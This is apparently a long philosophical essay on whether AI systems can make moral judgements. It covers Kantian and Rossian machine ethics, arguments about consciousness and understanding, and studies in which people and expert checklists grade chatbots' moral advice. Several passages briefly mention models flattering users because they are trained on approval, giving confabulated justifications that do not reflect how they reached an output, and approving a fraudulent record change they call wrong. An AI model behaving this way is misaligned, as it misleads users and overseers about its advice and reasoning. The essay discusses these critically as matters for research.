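Jan's death plays no part in this argument. The murder is wrong because murdering rivals would be a poor way to keep a job if everyone did it, and a person who held back for that reason would be closer to Ben than to Amira. A Kantian can reply that the real fault is making an exception of oneself, and that this fault is only exposed by the way the plan would fail if everyone followed it, but Jan still has very little place in that explanation.

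The proof about helping also has an odd result. Olson concludes that Karli must help somebody, but the formula for this duty still contains her original purpose, so it requires her to help somebody in order to have leisure time.

A test of this kind can also rule out harmless plans. Suppose you go to the cinema on Tuesday afternoons to avoid the crowds. If everyone who disliked crowds went then, the cinema would be packed and your plan would fail, but nobody thinks you are doing anything wrong.

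### Whether a machine can have duties

Manna and Nath would deny that a machine acted from duty even if someone repaired all this and its verdicts were always right. They argue that an AI system carries out commands that programmers chose in order to please users, so it follows hypothetical imperatives with the user's happiness as their end. It also has no choice. Kant held that "ought" does not apply to a holy will, which follows the moral law by its nature and cannot do otherwise. On Manna and Nath's view, a machine that cannot depart from its program is at best like the merchant, whose conduct merely conforms to duty.

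Bojanowski, in *Is Perfect AI Angelic?*, thinks that even this comparison is too generous. The merchant is aware of the moral law, and if he cheated he would know that he was violating it. An AI system has no such awareness, only statistical patterns, and like Pavlov's dog it has learned to do what other people regard as right. Bojanowski calls such systems "shmoral agents", meaning that they have a substitute for morality. (Whether moral judgement needs consciousness is a wider dispute, and not only among Kantians.)

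The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts more weight on autonomy. A moral person in Kant's sense imposes the moral law on themselves through their own reason, and AI systems do not, so they have no moral duties. Hanna (2025) argues that "Kantbots" are impossible and counts free will and practical agency as parts of intelligence.

The lack of temptation seems the weakest of these grounds. Manna and Nath quote Powers, who counts it in a machine's favour because a machine would not suffer from weakness of will. Kant thought a holy will, which has no temptations, was perfectly good. A machine without temptations might therefore have no duties, strictly speaking, and still reason well about morality. Language models may also have something like temptation. Training on people's approval can make a model tend to flatter, which works against honest answers. Bojanowski could reply that this is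 one statistical pattern competing with another, and that no one is struggling against a temptation.

The argument from free will fits a rule-based program better than a language model, which may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. But this variation comes from random draws, which are not choices. A more promising reply starts from Kant's view that everything in the world of experience, including human action, has a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one interpretation on which an act is free if we can also describe it as determined by reason. If this is right, a critic who points out that training determined a model's answer must also show that reasons had no part in determining it, which is at least partly a question for experiments.

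Autonomy is a harder condition for an AI system to meet. Upbringing shapes people's principles, as training shapes an AI system's, but Kant thinks a person can still recognise the moral law as a demand of their own reason. An AI system would have to do the same, and it would be difficult to find out whether it did, because a model trained on human writing can produce sentences about being bound by reason, and react to words such as "must", whether or not it recognises any obligation.

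Even if a machine has no duties, it might still be able to judge what duties people have. You can judge that your colleague ought to tell the customer about the £400 without having that duty yourself.

Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that AI systems are not moral agents but argues that they can still follow Kantian principles. She points out that we assess many things without praising or blaming them. If banking software overpays someone or a sniffer dog misses drugs, it has performed badly but not immorally. In her view, a grocer who has charged fair prices for so long that he no longer thinks about it still acts morally, because he is the kind of being that can deliberate. She told the University of Kansas, in *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, that children likewise copy honest behaviour before they are fully formed moral agents.

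The comparison with children is limited, because adults expect a child to understand the point of honesty later. Sanwoolu's argument does not depend on it. She proposes that an AI system use the universal-law test to form and check the maxims behind its actions, which requires reliable behaviour rather than a free will. In the 2011 version of *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers also accepts a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, and suggests that many people may do no better.

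Such a system could achieve good moral performance, and might even have moral competence in the sense Haas and colleagues use, but it would still not be acting from duty as Kant understood it.

Sanwoolu chooses the universal-law formula because the others make demands about rationality and the will that machines cannot meet. She relies on interpreters who hold that all the formulas give the same results. McDonald's cases cast some doubt on this, because the version of the test that Kim and colleagues wrote for machines permits arrangements that the Humanity Formula forbids. Sanwoolu would need a version that includes the fourth step and handles the cinema case better than FULL does.

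### Which facts belong in the maxim

Every version of the test starts from a maxim that somebody has already formulated. For the request about row 14, your maxim might be, "When a colleague asks me to tidy a spreadsheet, I will do it, in order to help her meet a deadline." This maxim passes the test, because if everyone followed it, tidying would still help people meet their deadlines, and it is hard to see why anyone would object to working in such an office.

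You might instead say, "When my firm has overcharged a customer, I will alter the record to stop the manager from finding out." If everyone with something to hide altered the records, managers would stop relying on them. Altering row 14 would then conceal nothing, so it fails the test.

Both descriptions are true, and you would press the same keys in either case. Olson gives a more extreme pair, in which Karli's murder of Jan is redescribed as "karli destroys a collection of cells". FULL might permit the act under that second description. Olson acknowledges that the logic assumes a properly specified maxim, and calls this "a sincere limitation".

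Adding detail doesn't solve the problem, because a description can also be too specific. If your maxim mentions the customer's name, the exact sum and the row number, hardly anyone else could ever act on it. Making it a universal law would then change almost nothing, and managers would go on trusting their records. Olson left circumstances out of FULL's maxims partly to stop people from tailoring them this way.

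That has a drawback, as Olson's example of a surgeon shows. A surgeon cuts into a willing patient to save her life, and FULL permits this because cutting would still save lives if it were the universal practice. But cutting into a patient who had refused the operation might also save her life. The moral difference is the patient's consent, which enters the proof only if whoever describes the action includes it.

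Kant has a partial answer, because your maxim is the principle you actually act on, not just any true description of what you do. Someone who wants to hide the overcharge cannot honestly claim to be tidying. This rules out excuses, but a person who never realised what the change was for really would be acting on the harmless maxim. A chatbot that receives only the message about row 14 is in a similar position, because the message doesn't reveal the colleague's purpose.

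The philosopher Barbara Herman took up this problem in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993). She argued that people bring "rules of moral salience" to Kant's test. They learn these rules as they grow up, and use them to pick out the features of a situation that call for moral attention, such as whether an action would deceive or injure someone. The rules are not duties and do not give verdicts. If you have learned that deception matters, you will recognise that it belongs in your maxim, and the test can then show whether your reason for deceiving is good enough. Without such rules, you would not know when to use the test or what to put into it.

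If Herman is right, much of moral judgement happens before the test begins, in what the literature calls moral sensitivity. That would also weaken the claim that FULL can do without built-in moral intuitions, and Olson grants that FULL may only reduce the need for them. A machine could prove theorems faultlessly and still approve the change to row 14, much as ChatGPT wrote a working function for picking good scientists without addressing what makes a scientist good.

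Rules of salience can also be bad. A society may raise its children not to notice when certain people suffer. The universal-law test will not correct this if their maxims never mention that suffering, and a model trained on that society's writing could learn the same blind spot.

People use practical judgement to form maxims that include the morally salient facts. In response to the problem of context, Sanwoolu argues that AI systems have a functional equivalent in the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. How a transformer processes each word depends on the words around it, so "tidy" can have a different effect when "overcharge" appears nearby.

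This shows that a model can be sensitive to context, but Herman's rules require more. The same mechanism also processes the Friday deadline, the row number and the politeness of the request. Something else, presumably training, has to make the customer's loss count for more than these. Training may well do that to some extent, but the network's design does not guarantee it, so we would have to test particular models to find out.

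### Duties that compete

Kant's perfect duties allow no exceptions for convenience, which makes it hard to see what to do when two duties conflict. The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave a different account in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, and on the way you come across an accident and could help the victims. Ross thought you should stop and help, although the promise still counts for something.

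Ross called considerations of this kind prima facie duties, meaning that each one would settle what you ought to do if nothing opposed it. His list includes keeping promises, making up for wrongs you have done, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving yourself and not harming people. When these duties conflict, you have to judge which is weightiest in the circumstances, and that one is your actual duty. Ross thought some were generally more pressing than others, with not harming people ahead of helping them, but he offered no formula for weighing them. He also thought that we can be certain of the prima facie duties but never of the final judgement.

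In row 14, gratitude counts in your colleague's favour because she covered for you last year. On the other side are the harm to the customer, the firm's duty to repay the customer and your duty to be honest with the manager. Ross's list would help a machine with part of Herman's problem by giving it things to look for, but the machine would still have to recognise that "tidy up" meant "conceal".

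Weighing the duties would be harder to program. A designer could give each duty a fixed number and add them up, but in Ross's view a duty's weight depends on the case. How much gratitude matters, for example, depends on what your colleague did for you and what she is asking in return. A model could instead learn to weigh duties from human judgements about many cases. Kim and colleagues would object that this derives what people ought to do from what they happen to think. Ross would have objected less, at least if the judgements came from thoughtful people, because he treated their considered convictions as the data of ethics.

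Ross also separated the rightness of an act from the motive behind it. On his view, Ben does the right thing when he leaves row 14 alone, even though fear is not an admirable motive. A machine without a good will could therefore still reach correct verdicts. But it would need to respond to changes in the weight of each consideration. If the overcharge were 40p instead of £400, the case for telling the manager would be weaker. A machine that weighed duties as Ross describes should then be less confident in its answer, even if the answer stayed the same.

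## Whether moral judgement needs consciousness, feeling or understanding

Many philosophers, not only Kantians, would deny that a machine had made a moral judgement even if it weighed duties as Ross describes and got row 14 right. Some hold that a moral judge has to be able to feel pain. Others think it needs a life of its own, with decisions it can regret, or an understanding of why an act is wrong.

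A being has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that being. A person who touches a hot stove feels the burn, whereas a thermostat registers the temperature without feeling anything. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain.

Most of the arguments concern moral agency, which *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) roughly defines as the capacity to make moral judgements and bear moral obligations. A machine without obligations might still make moral judgements, so an argument that it cannot act morally, or that nobody could fairly blame it, may not show that it cannot make them.

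### Feeling and valuing

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise for it, all without any sympathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble such creatures in some respects, because they make decisions about hiring and prison that people used to make. Her argument that neither can be a moral agent runs roughly like this:

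1. To act for a moral reason, you have to value something.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz admits that she can't prove premise 3, but she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either, and she sees no good evidence that algorithms feel anything. The controversial claim is premise 2, that valuing requires feeling. Without feeling, she says, an AI's "values" are only items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

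One of her examples is a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. In her view, the person's difficulty is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no idea what aching arms feel like and no desire to relieve them. She follows David Hume in holding that belief alone never moves anyone to act morally. When we think of hurting somebody, we remember what pain is like and flinch. She requires some experience of pain, but not of the same pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

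Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, denies that desire needs any feeling. In one example, Thea wants a marker to write on the whiteboard. Wanting it doesn't feel like anything to her, but the desire combines with her beliefs and leads her to look for one. Philosophers in Hume's tradition now commonly define desire by this role in producing action. If they are right, a machine could satisfy Hume's condition by having a state with the same role.

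Véliz could answer that Thea wants the marker only because of something else she cares about. Semler traces Thea's reasons back to her wish to share her knowledge and finds no special feeling in that wish either. Even if tracing them further leads to a sense of fulfilment, that feeling might result from getting what she wants rather than be part of wanting it.

Semler also questions whether we need to feel pain ourselves to understand why hurting others is wrong. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but many people understand that it would be wrong to make one suffer. Having been sad is not enough to understand depression, and a depressed friend might reasonably object if someone claimed it was.

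The people in these examples are all conscious, so Véliz can say that they understand the octopus because they have at least some experience of pain to start from. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes her claim partly speculative. She asks anyone who insists that some experience of pain is necessary to explain why knowing that pain is bad would not be enough, and how a little experience of pain helps with the rest of morality.

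Row 14 makes the second of these hard to explain. The customer may never notice the overcharge, so perhaps nobody will feel any pain. Altering the record still wrongs her, because it hides a debt. It is hard to see how remembering a burnt hand would help you grasp that. Véliz might reply that a being that had never minded anything could not see why a debt matters. But if minding is a kind of desire, Semler has already offered an account of desire that doesn't require feeling. Premise 2 remains unproven, though Semler's examples don't refute it.

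Semler does not rest her case on companies, which might seem to be a counterexample to Véliz because we blame them for wrongdoing even though they have no feelings of their own. Her reason is that a company is made up of people who do have feelings.

Language models have weakened some of Véliz's supporting evidence. She wrote in 2021 that you cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. Her example was the software that some American for-profit colleges used to find poor and vulnerable people to advertise to, which could not wonder whether the work was wrong or refuse to do it. But ChatGPT refused some of The Intercept's requests for screening software, and if you tell a chatbot that the firm has already refunded the £400, it may well change its advice about row 14. Véliz could say that this news is just another input. She would then have to explain why the same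 sentence is a reason for a human reader. Her answer would be that the human can feel, which is what Semler disputes.

Véliz says her more important worry is practical. If we blame software for harm, the people who designed and deployed it may escape blame. That is a good reason to hold companies responsible for their products, but it doesn't show whether the products make judgements. A manager is responsible for a trainee's mistakes even though the trainee can think.

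### Rules, examples and acting for reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser published two arguments against machine moral judgement in 2015. One concerns rules:

1. No set of rules captures morality, so moral judgement is more than applying rules.
2. A machine can only apply rules that somebody has programmed into it.
3. So a machine cannot make moral judgements.

Véliz supports premise 1 with an example. A programmer who wants a robot not to cause suffering might tell it never to make people cry. The robot then refuses to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the robot will eventually meet a case that no exception covers, because the rule is only a stand-in for not causing suffering.

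The argument's conclusion about machines depends on premise 2, which is false of language models. ChatGPT learned from examples, as children learn much of what they know about cruelty, and nobody wrote it a rule about crying or vaccination. Semler makes the general point that if the difficulty is in writing morality down, the problem is with how people program machines.

A trained network is still a program, in which fixed numbers and arithmetic determine every probability, but premise 1 is about rules that a person could state and follow, such as "never lie except to save a life". Any list of such rules may well leave out part of morality, but it doesn't follow that no calculation could produce good moral judgements. That would follow only if human brains do something no calculation could reproduce, and the argument gives no reason to think they do.

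Véliz describes morality as know-how more than knowledge of facts. People mostly acquire know-how through practice and correction, as when they learn to ride a bicycle. If she is right, a system that learns from many cases has better prospects than a theorem prover such as Olson's FULL, which works from written premises.

Only the argument's worry about stand-ins survives. Developers train models partly on people's approval, which is a stand-in for being right, much as not crying was a stand-in for not suffering. A trained model might therefore go wrong in unfamiliar cases, and it has no list of exceptions that anyone could inspect beforehand. This gives researchers a prediction they can check about where machines will fail, but it no longer shows that machines cannot judge.

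The other argument from 2015 concerns the reasons behind an action, and learning from examples does not answer it:

1. To make a moral judgement, you have to treat some consideration as a reason.
2. Treating something as a reason requires beliefs and desires.
3. Machines have neither.
4. So machines cannot make moral judgements.

A machine could learn from a million examples to leave records like row 14 alone and still be in Ben's position. Two of the philosophers, Jenkins and Purves, later joined Talbot in arguing that robots cannot act for reasons because they lack consciousness.

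Semler replies by dividing responsiveness to moral reasons into three capacities. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a short route, on which he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one, on which nobody gets hurt. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short route, and act on that reason, so that he takes the longer route but would have taken the short one if nobody had been there. Semler sees no need for feeling in any of this. She grants that feelings help people notice suffering quickly, but they also mislead them, for instance when fear or self-interest gets in the way.

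In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent, but that existing language models have no mental states and very little of the required moral competence. She therefore accepts premise 3 for the systems she examined, which date from January 2025 or earlier, but denies that a lack of consciousness is what disqualifies them. Whether she is right about those systems depends on what it takes to have a belief.

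### Whose decision it is

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) raises a different objection, one that does not depend on what goes on inside a machine. The paper draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita and starts with the example of a son at a hospital.

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they stop, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who taught that we should do what is best for the greatest number, although he often put his own family first. He left no instructions. Adam cannot decide, so he consults an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

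Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about a noisy engine. Brian and Charles are being sensible. If the advice turns out to be bad, they can console themselves that they relied on a good source. Adam has no such comfort, and any remorse he feels will be about his own decision. Sparrow's argument is roughly this:

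1. A moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it, so nobody else can settle it for them.
2. The force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it.
3. A machine has no life of the relevant kind.
4. So a machine can offer only a shallow imitation of ethics.

Adam seems to have treated the decision too lightly. But he would have treated it just as lightly if he had phoned the panel of experts and obeyed them without thinking. His mistake was to hand over the decision, and it doesn't matter much whether he handed it to software or to professors. The case supports premise 1, but that premise alone doesn't distinguish a machine from a human adviser.

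The argument against machines therefore depends on premise 2. Sparrow accepts that anyone can provide facts about Zack's chances or explain a moral theory, but he thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. We take such a person seriously partly because of their sincerity and compassion, which we recognise in their face and bearing as well as their words.

Gogoshin's *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (2023) changes the story. An AI called Hal has spent so long with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, and time is short. He asks Hal what to do because Hal knows him better than anyone, just as he knew his father better than anyone. He accepts that he will be responsible, as he would be if he had asked a friend. Gogoshin expects few people to criticise this Adam.

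Hal is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because predicting someone's judgement is different from making one. A biographer could predict what a cruel king would have done with a prisoner while thinking it monstrous. Hal can tell Adam which choice fits Adam's values, but those values might be selfish. Gogoshin concedes that Hal need not have values of its own, and that a good adviser should sometimes raise considerations the person being advised has missed.

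A smaller example in the same paper is more damaging to Sparrow's argument. You might read a moral message on a tea towel, think it over and decide to apply it to your own relationships. You know nothing about who wrote it, and the manufacturer probably only wanted to sell tea towels. Any force the message has comes from what it says.

Sparrow can fairly reply that the reader of the tea towel does all the judging. But having the standing to advise someone is different from being able to judge. A nineteen-year-old who has never lost anybody may lack the standing to tell Adam what to do, yet still judge the case correctly and for good reasons. Sparrow's argument better explains why a chatbot's condolences can sound hollow than why a chatbot couldn't judge.

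Gogoshin agrees that remorse seems especially important to a moral character, since the prospect of guilt restrains people and the experience of it can reform them. But this does not show that every moral system must work as human morality does. Like Powers, Gogoshin expects a machine to act on its own moral conclusions more reliably than a person would. This is optimistic, given that some models have offered sophisticated moral justifications while making much cruder choices.

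### What understanding consists of

Adam is shallow partly because he does not understand the app's advice and cannot say why it is right. If the organs could save one person instead of three, he would have to consult the app again.

The philosopher Alison Hills gave an account of moral understanding in 2009 that makes this precise, and Semler uses it in her reply to the consciousness requirement. On Hills's account, understanding why something is so consists of six abilities. Suppose the conclusion is that you should not alter row 14, and the reason is that doing so would hide a debt from the customer. For the similar case, suppose that a colleague asks you to backdate a safety inspection that never took place. Each ability suggests a test for a machine:

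| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Follow somebody else's explanation | Give an explanation with one faulty step and ask where it fails |
| Explain the conclusion in your own words | Ask why altering the row is wrong, without using "honest" or "fraud" |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Describe what the change would conceal and ask whether to make it |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Describe what the false inspection date would conceal and ask whether to enter it |
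| Give the right reason for the conclusion | Say that altering the row is wrong and offer several true facts, including the Friday deadline, as the reason |
| Give the right reason for a similar conclusion | Say that backdating the inspection is wrong and ask why |

Researchers could test a language model for all of these abilities. The ability to explain something in its own words is the hardest to assess, because everything a model writes draws on other people's sentences. Much of what people write does too, but a person rarely has millions of pages to draw on. The similar cases are more informative, because a memorised explanation is less likely to fit them. But false inspection records are a familiar kind of scandal, so a convincing test would need a case unlike anything in the training text. Understanding comes in degrees, so a model could have some of these abilities in simple cases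 but not in complicated ones.

Hills's account gives Semler an argument on the machine's side:

1. To judge in the light of reasons, you have to understand why an act is right or wrong.
2. Understanding this consists in having the six abilities.
3. A machine could have all six without feeling anything.
4. So lack of feeling does not prevent a machine from having the understanding that moral judgement needs.

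Premise 2 is the crucial one. If understanding consists in these abilities, it makes no sense to say that a machine that has them only simulates understanding. If the abilities are only signs of something further, a sceptic can accept every test result and still deny that the machine understands. John Searle took the sceptical side about language in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. His answers convince readers outside the room that he knows Chinese, although he doesn't know a word of it.

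Another objection is that Hills puts too much weight on explanation. Semler cites Sliwa, who argued in 2017 that such accounts confuse having moral understanding with being able to put it into words. A child may see that a joke was cruel but be unable to explain why, so a test that relies on explanations will tend to underrate the child's understanding. With language models, such a test is more likely to overrate understanding, because they can articulate almost anything. That is a reason to give more weight to the abilities that involve reaching conclusions in new cases.

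Sliwa also thinks that emotional experience gives people a fuller grasp of what makes an act wrong, but she allows other routes to moral understanding. Wallach and Vallor set a higher standard: a holistic and "richly embodied" understanding of moral life, which would exclude any system without a body. Semler doubts that most people would meet that standard either, because they often judge by intuition and find their own moral views confusing.

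### Behaviour as the standard

If nobody can agree on what understanding is, it is tempting to stop asking whether machines have it. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes doing so for language models that companies want to use in morally important roles. His position, which he calls moral functionalism, amounts to this:

1. What matters before we give a system such a role is whether it reliably behaves as a moral person would.
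2. We can assess this from outside, without knowing what happens inside the system.
3. So a system can be fit for the role whether or not it understands anything.

For Brophy, reliable behaviour includes responding to the morally relevant factors, accepting correction and giving explanations that satisfy people. His ten criteria include "moral concordance", which means that outputs stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses, and "context sensitivity", which means that they change appropriately with the situation. Others include resistance to manipulation, openness to correction, acknowledgement of reasonable disagreement, and moral imagination. He applies the criteria to imaginary dilemmas for a driverless public bus and considers GPT-4o's handling of them impressive. He admits that nobody yet has good measures for many of the criteria.

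Brophy expects the objection that this is "moral fakery". He accepts the comparison with an actor who plays a virtuous person without being one, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He also points out that people often reach moral verdicts by intuition and make up the reasons afterwards.

To reach this position, Brophy grants that language models have no moral agency or genuine understanding, and he leaves responsibility with designers, companies or regulators. When he says that a model has moral competence, he means that it behaves reliably, so his "competence" is close to what Haas and colleagues call performance. His view differs from functionalism in the philosophy of mind, which holds that a belief or desire is a state with the right causes and effects. A functionalist can say that a machine with the right states really judges, whereas Brophy says only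 that we can use the machine without deciding whether it does.

The whole argument depends on premise 1, which is plausible for a bus but less so for a confidant. Passengers mainly need the bus to brake. But even with a bus, we infer reliability from past behaviour, and the inference is safer if we know what caused that behaviour. Ben's record, for example, was perfect for as long as the software logged every edit, so the record alone couldn't show how he would behave without the logging.

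The weakest part of the proposal is what Brophy calls "sound confabulation", a well-reasoned justification that may not describe how the model reached its output. He thinks such explanations still help with oversight and debugging. They can help a user decide whether to accept a recommendation, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who produced it. But they could hinder debugging, since an engineer who believes a false account of the cause will repair the wrong thing.

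Agreement with accepted norms is also a doubtful standard when the norms are bad. Brophy's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he has always been taught that this is wrong. A model trained on the writing of Huck's society might condemn him. Partly for this reason, Brophy includes moral imagination among his criteria. But an evaluator must then distinguish a model that rejects a norm because it is bad from one that merely fails to follow a good norm. To do this, the evaluator must make a moral judgement and probably examine the model's reasons.

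Semler rejects Brophy's standard, arguing in her thesis that delegating moral decisions to current AI systems is wrong even if their outputs are accurate and reliable, because it replaces moral action with mere behaviour. On that view, it would be wrong to let software decide whether to withdraw Zack's treatment, even if it always chose correctly. Her objection is weaker in the bus case, because hardly anyone wants a driver to deliberate before braking.

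### What kind of thing a judgement is

The disagreements about feeling and understanding partly reflect different views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true.

Cognitivists think a moral judgement is a belief. To judge that altering row 14 is wrong is to believe that it is wrong, just as one can believe that the row records an overcharge. This view is the most favourable to machines, because beliefs do not seem to involve feeling. Semler gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country. The belief leads her to take her passport when she travels to Zurich, but having it does not feel like anything.

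A machine would still need beliefs, and philosophers disagree about what those are. Representationalists look for an internal state that represents what is believed. Interpretationists say a system has a belief if attributing it makes good sense of the system's behaviour. Functionalists ask whether some state has the right causal connections to inputs, other states and actions. Whether a model meets any of these conditions is partly an empirical question. If a model calls the change to row 14 wrong but approves it when you reword the question, an interpretationist will struggle to say what it believes.

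Semler's thesis concludes that existing systems have no beliefs on either the representationalist or the interpretationist account. The interpretationist part of that conclusion depends on how models behave, so it may not hold for newer models, which may behave more consistently.

A cognitivist also has to ask what the belief is about, because a model trained on human writing might believe that people call fraud wrong without believing that fraud is wrong. The two beliefs lead to the same answer about row 14 but to different answers about Huck Finn, at least if the model has learned mainly from people who approved of slavery.

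Expressivists deny that a moral judgement describes anything. A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that calling a theft wrong expresses disapproval of it, much as describing it in a tone of horror would. If disapproval is a feeling, a machine without feelings has no disapproval to express, so it makes no moral judgement when it calls something "wrong". Véliz's conclusion would then follow quickly.

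Later expressivists rely less on feeling. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard treats a judgement about what one ought to do as something like a plan. You judge that you ought to leave row 14 alone if you plan to leave it alone, and also plan to do so if you were the colleague who made the mistake. A machine might be able to have such a plan, and Semler holds that intentions, which she links to planning, need no feeling.

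According to Semler, Rodogno argued in 2016 that emotion is part of the concept of wrongness, and that nobody can use "morally wrong" correctly without knowing when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares a being without emotions to a blind person with a device that identifies colours by touch. She could call a tomato red, but she would miss the connections between colours and moods that depend on how colours look. Semler answers that the blind person does have the concept of red, and can learn that blue calms people and even why. In the same way, a machine might learn when guilt or anger is appropriate without feeling either. We could find out only by trying whether it would apply that knowledge as well as a person does.

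Another dispute, which cuts across the others, is about motivation. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it, at least in a rational person. Externalists think you can judge that an act is wrong and not care at all. Psychopaths are the usual test case. Véliz says they can report what other people consider right and wrong but have no moral conviction of their own, and takes them as evidence that intelligence alone does not produce moral agency. Semler thinks they may be moral agents, but bad ones, who apply moral concepts correctly and then ignore them. She adds that many also have trouble governing their own behaviour, so if anything disqualifies them from moral agency, it may not be their lack of sympathy.

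A language model that discusses fraud intelligently but has no concern for its victims would be in much the same position. An externalist could still credit it with moral judgements. An internalist would want some sign of motivation, and would have to decide whether a steady tendency to act on its verdicts is enough. Véliz would say no, since she regards talk of an AI's "drives" as misleading unless the AI can feel them. Semler would say it might be, because people sometimes do what is right simply because it is right, whatever they expect to feel.

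If a tendency to act is enough, you could test for it by giving the model access to the accounts and asking it to tidy up row 14. If the model explains why the change would be wrong and then makes it, an internalist would have to conclude that the model was irrational, as people sometimes are, or that it never judged the change to be wrong. An externalist could accept that it made the judgement and was indifferent to it.

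## How people and philosophers grade models' moral answers

An externalist who accepts that a model has judged the change to row 14 to be wrong can still ask whether it judged well. Researchers usually find out by having somebody grade what the model wrote. They first asked members of the public to grade the answers. More recently, they have had philosophers write a checklist for each case, which another language model applies.

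### Ratings by the public

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen and colleagues later suggested a moral version. In its comparative form, the machine passes if its moral answers seem no worse than a person's, and the judge doesn't have to identify which answers came from the machine.

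*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind with GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 American adults read moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, and rated their quality without knowing the source. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. They then tried to identify the computer's answers and did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed one closer to Turing's. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they seemed better than the human ones.

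Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes two studies that compared a model's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a weekly column in the New York Times Magazine. Appiah is a harder comparison than most people because he writes moral evaluations for a living. In one of the studies, published in 2025 as *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues found that 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

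The other study came from a team at the Wharton School that included Christian Terwiesch. University students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online found no significant difference in value between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the model "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". GPT-4's training data included many of Appiah's earlier columns, though not the dilemmas in the study.

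The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the use of online raters. He sees no reason to trust the average of many hurried readers over Appiah, who may have thought for a long time before reaching an answer that they find hard to accept. The objection is strongest when the right answer is unwelcome. If a reader writes in hoping to hear that he may skip his brother's wedding, a columnist who says he must go will probably seem less kind than one who finds him an excuse.

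Marcus's objection is weaker against the Wharton study because some of its raters were experts. But "no significant difference" means only that the study did not detect one, and with a small group of experts it could easily miss a real difference.

Style may also affect the ratings. Suppose two chatbots answer your question about row 14. One writes, "Don't touch it. Tell the customer." The other writes three warm paragraphs about how much you value your colleague, says that reasonable people could disagree, and concludes that a small correction to the record might be the compassionate choice. The first answer is better, but some raters would prefer the second. Terwiesch said it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's moral advice from its delivery, since a persuasive writer can also persuade you that the advice is good. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial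 moral advisors* notes that emotional expressions, personal viewpoints and displays of confidence make a chatbot seem more human, particularly when it gives moral advice.

Hiding the source removes one bias but does not solve this problem. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that people's trust in ethical advice depends partly on whether they know an AI wrote it. If the people in Aharoni's experiment could pick out GPT-4's answers afterwards, something in the writing set those answers apart and may already have affected the ratings. A better experiment would have one editor rewrite Appiah's reasoning and the model's in the same style and at the same length.

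Asking the public to grade these answers is also somewhat circular, because developers train chatbots partly on people's approval. If people prefer a chatbot's answers in an experiment, this is partly a sign that the training worked.

### A checklist for each dilemma

Philosophers can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what a good answer should contain. The largest attempt is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas with 23,018 criteria for grading the answers. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue when the most reliable climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. If the team turns back, it will lose its only chance that season to collect medical data. In about two-fifths of the cases, an AI has to make the decision itself, such as one that tutors chess students who have come to depend on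 its suggestions.

The researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, most of whom had a doctorate. An expert wrote at least 20 criteria for each case, and a second expert revised the list. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something essential to a good answer, to −3, for something that would make the answer actively harmful or invalidate its reasoning. In the Himalayan case, an answer gets +3 for recognising that if the strongest climber is ill, the others may be in danger too, and −3 for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague.

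The criteria include whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, explains how they bear on one another, offers useful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Most lists do not require a particular verdict. Under the climbing list, an answer earns credit for a clear conclusion, whether that is to go on or turn back.

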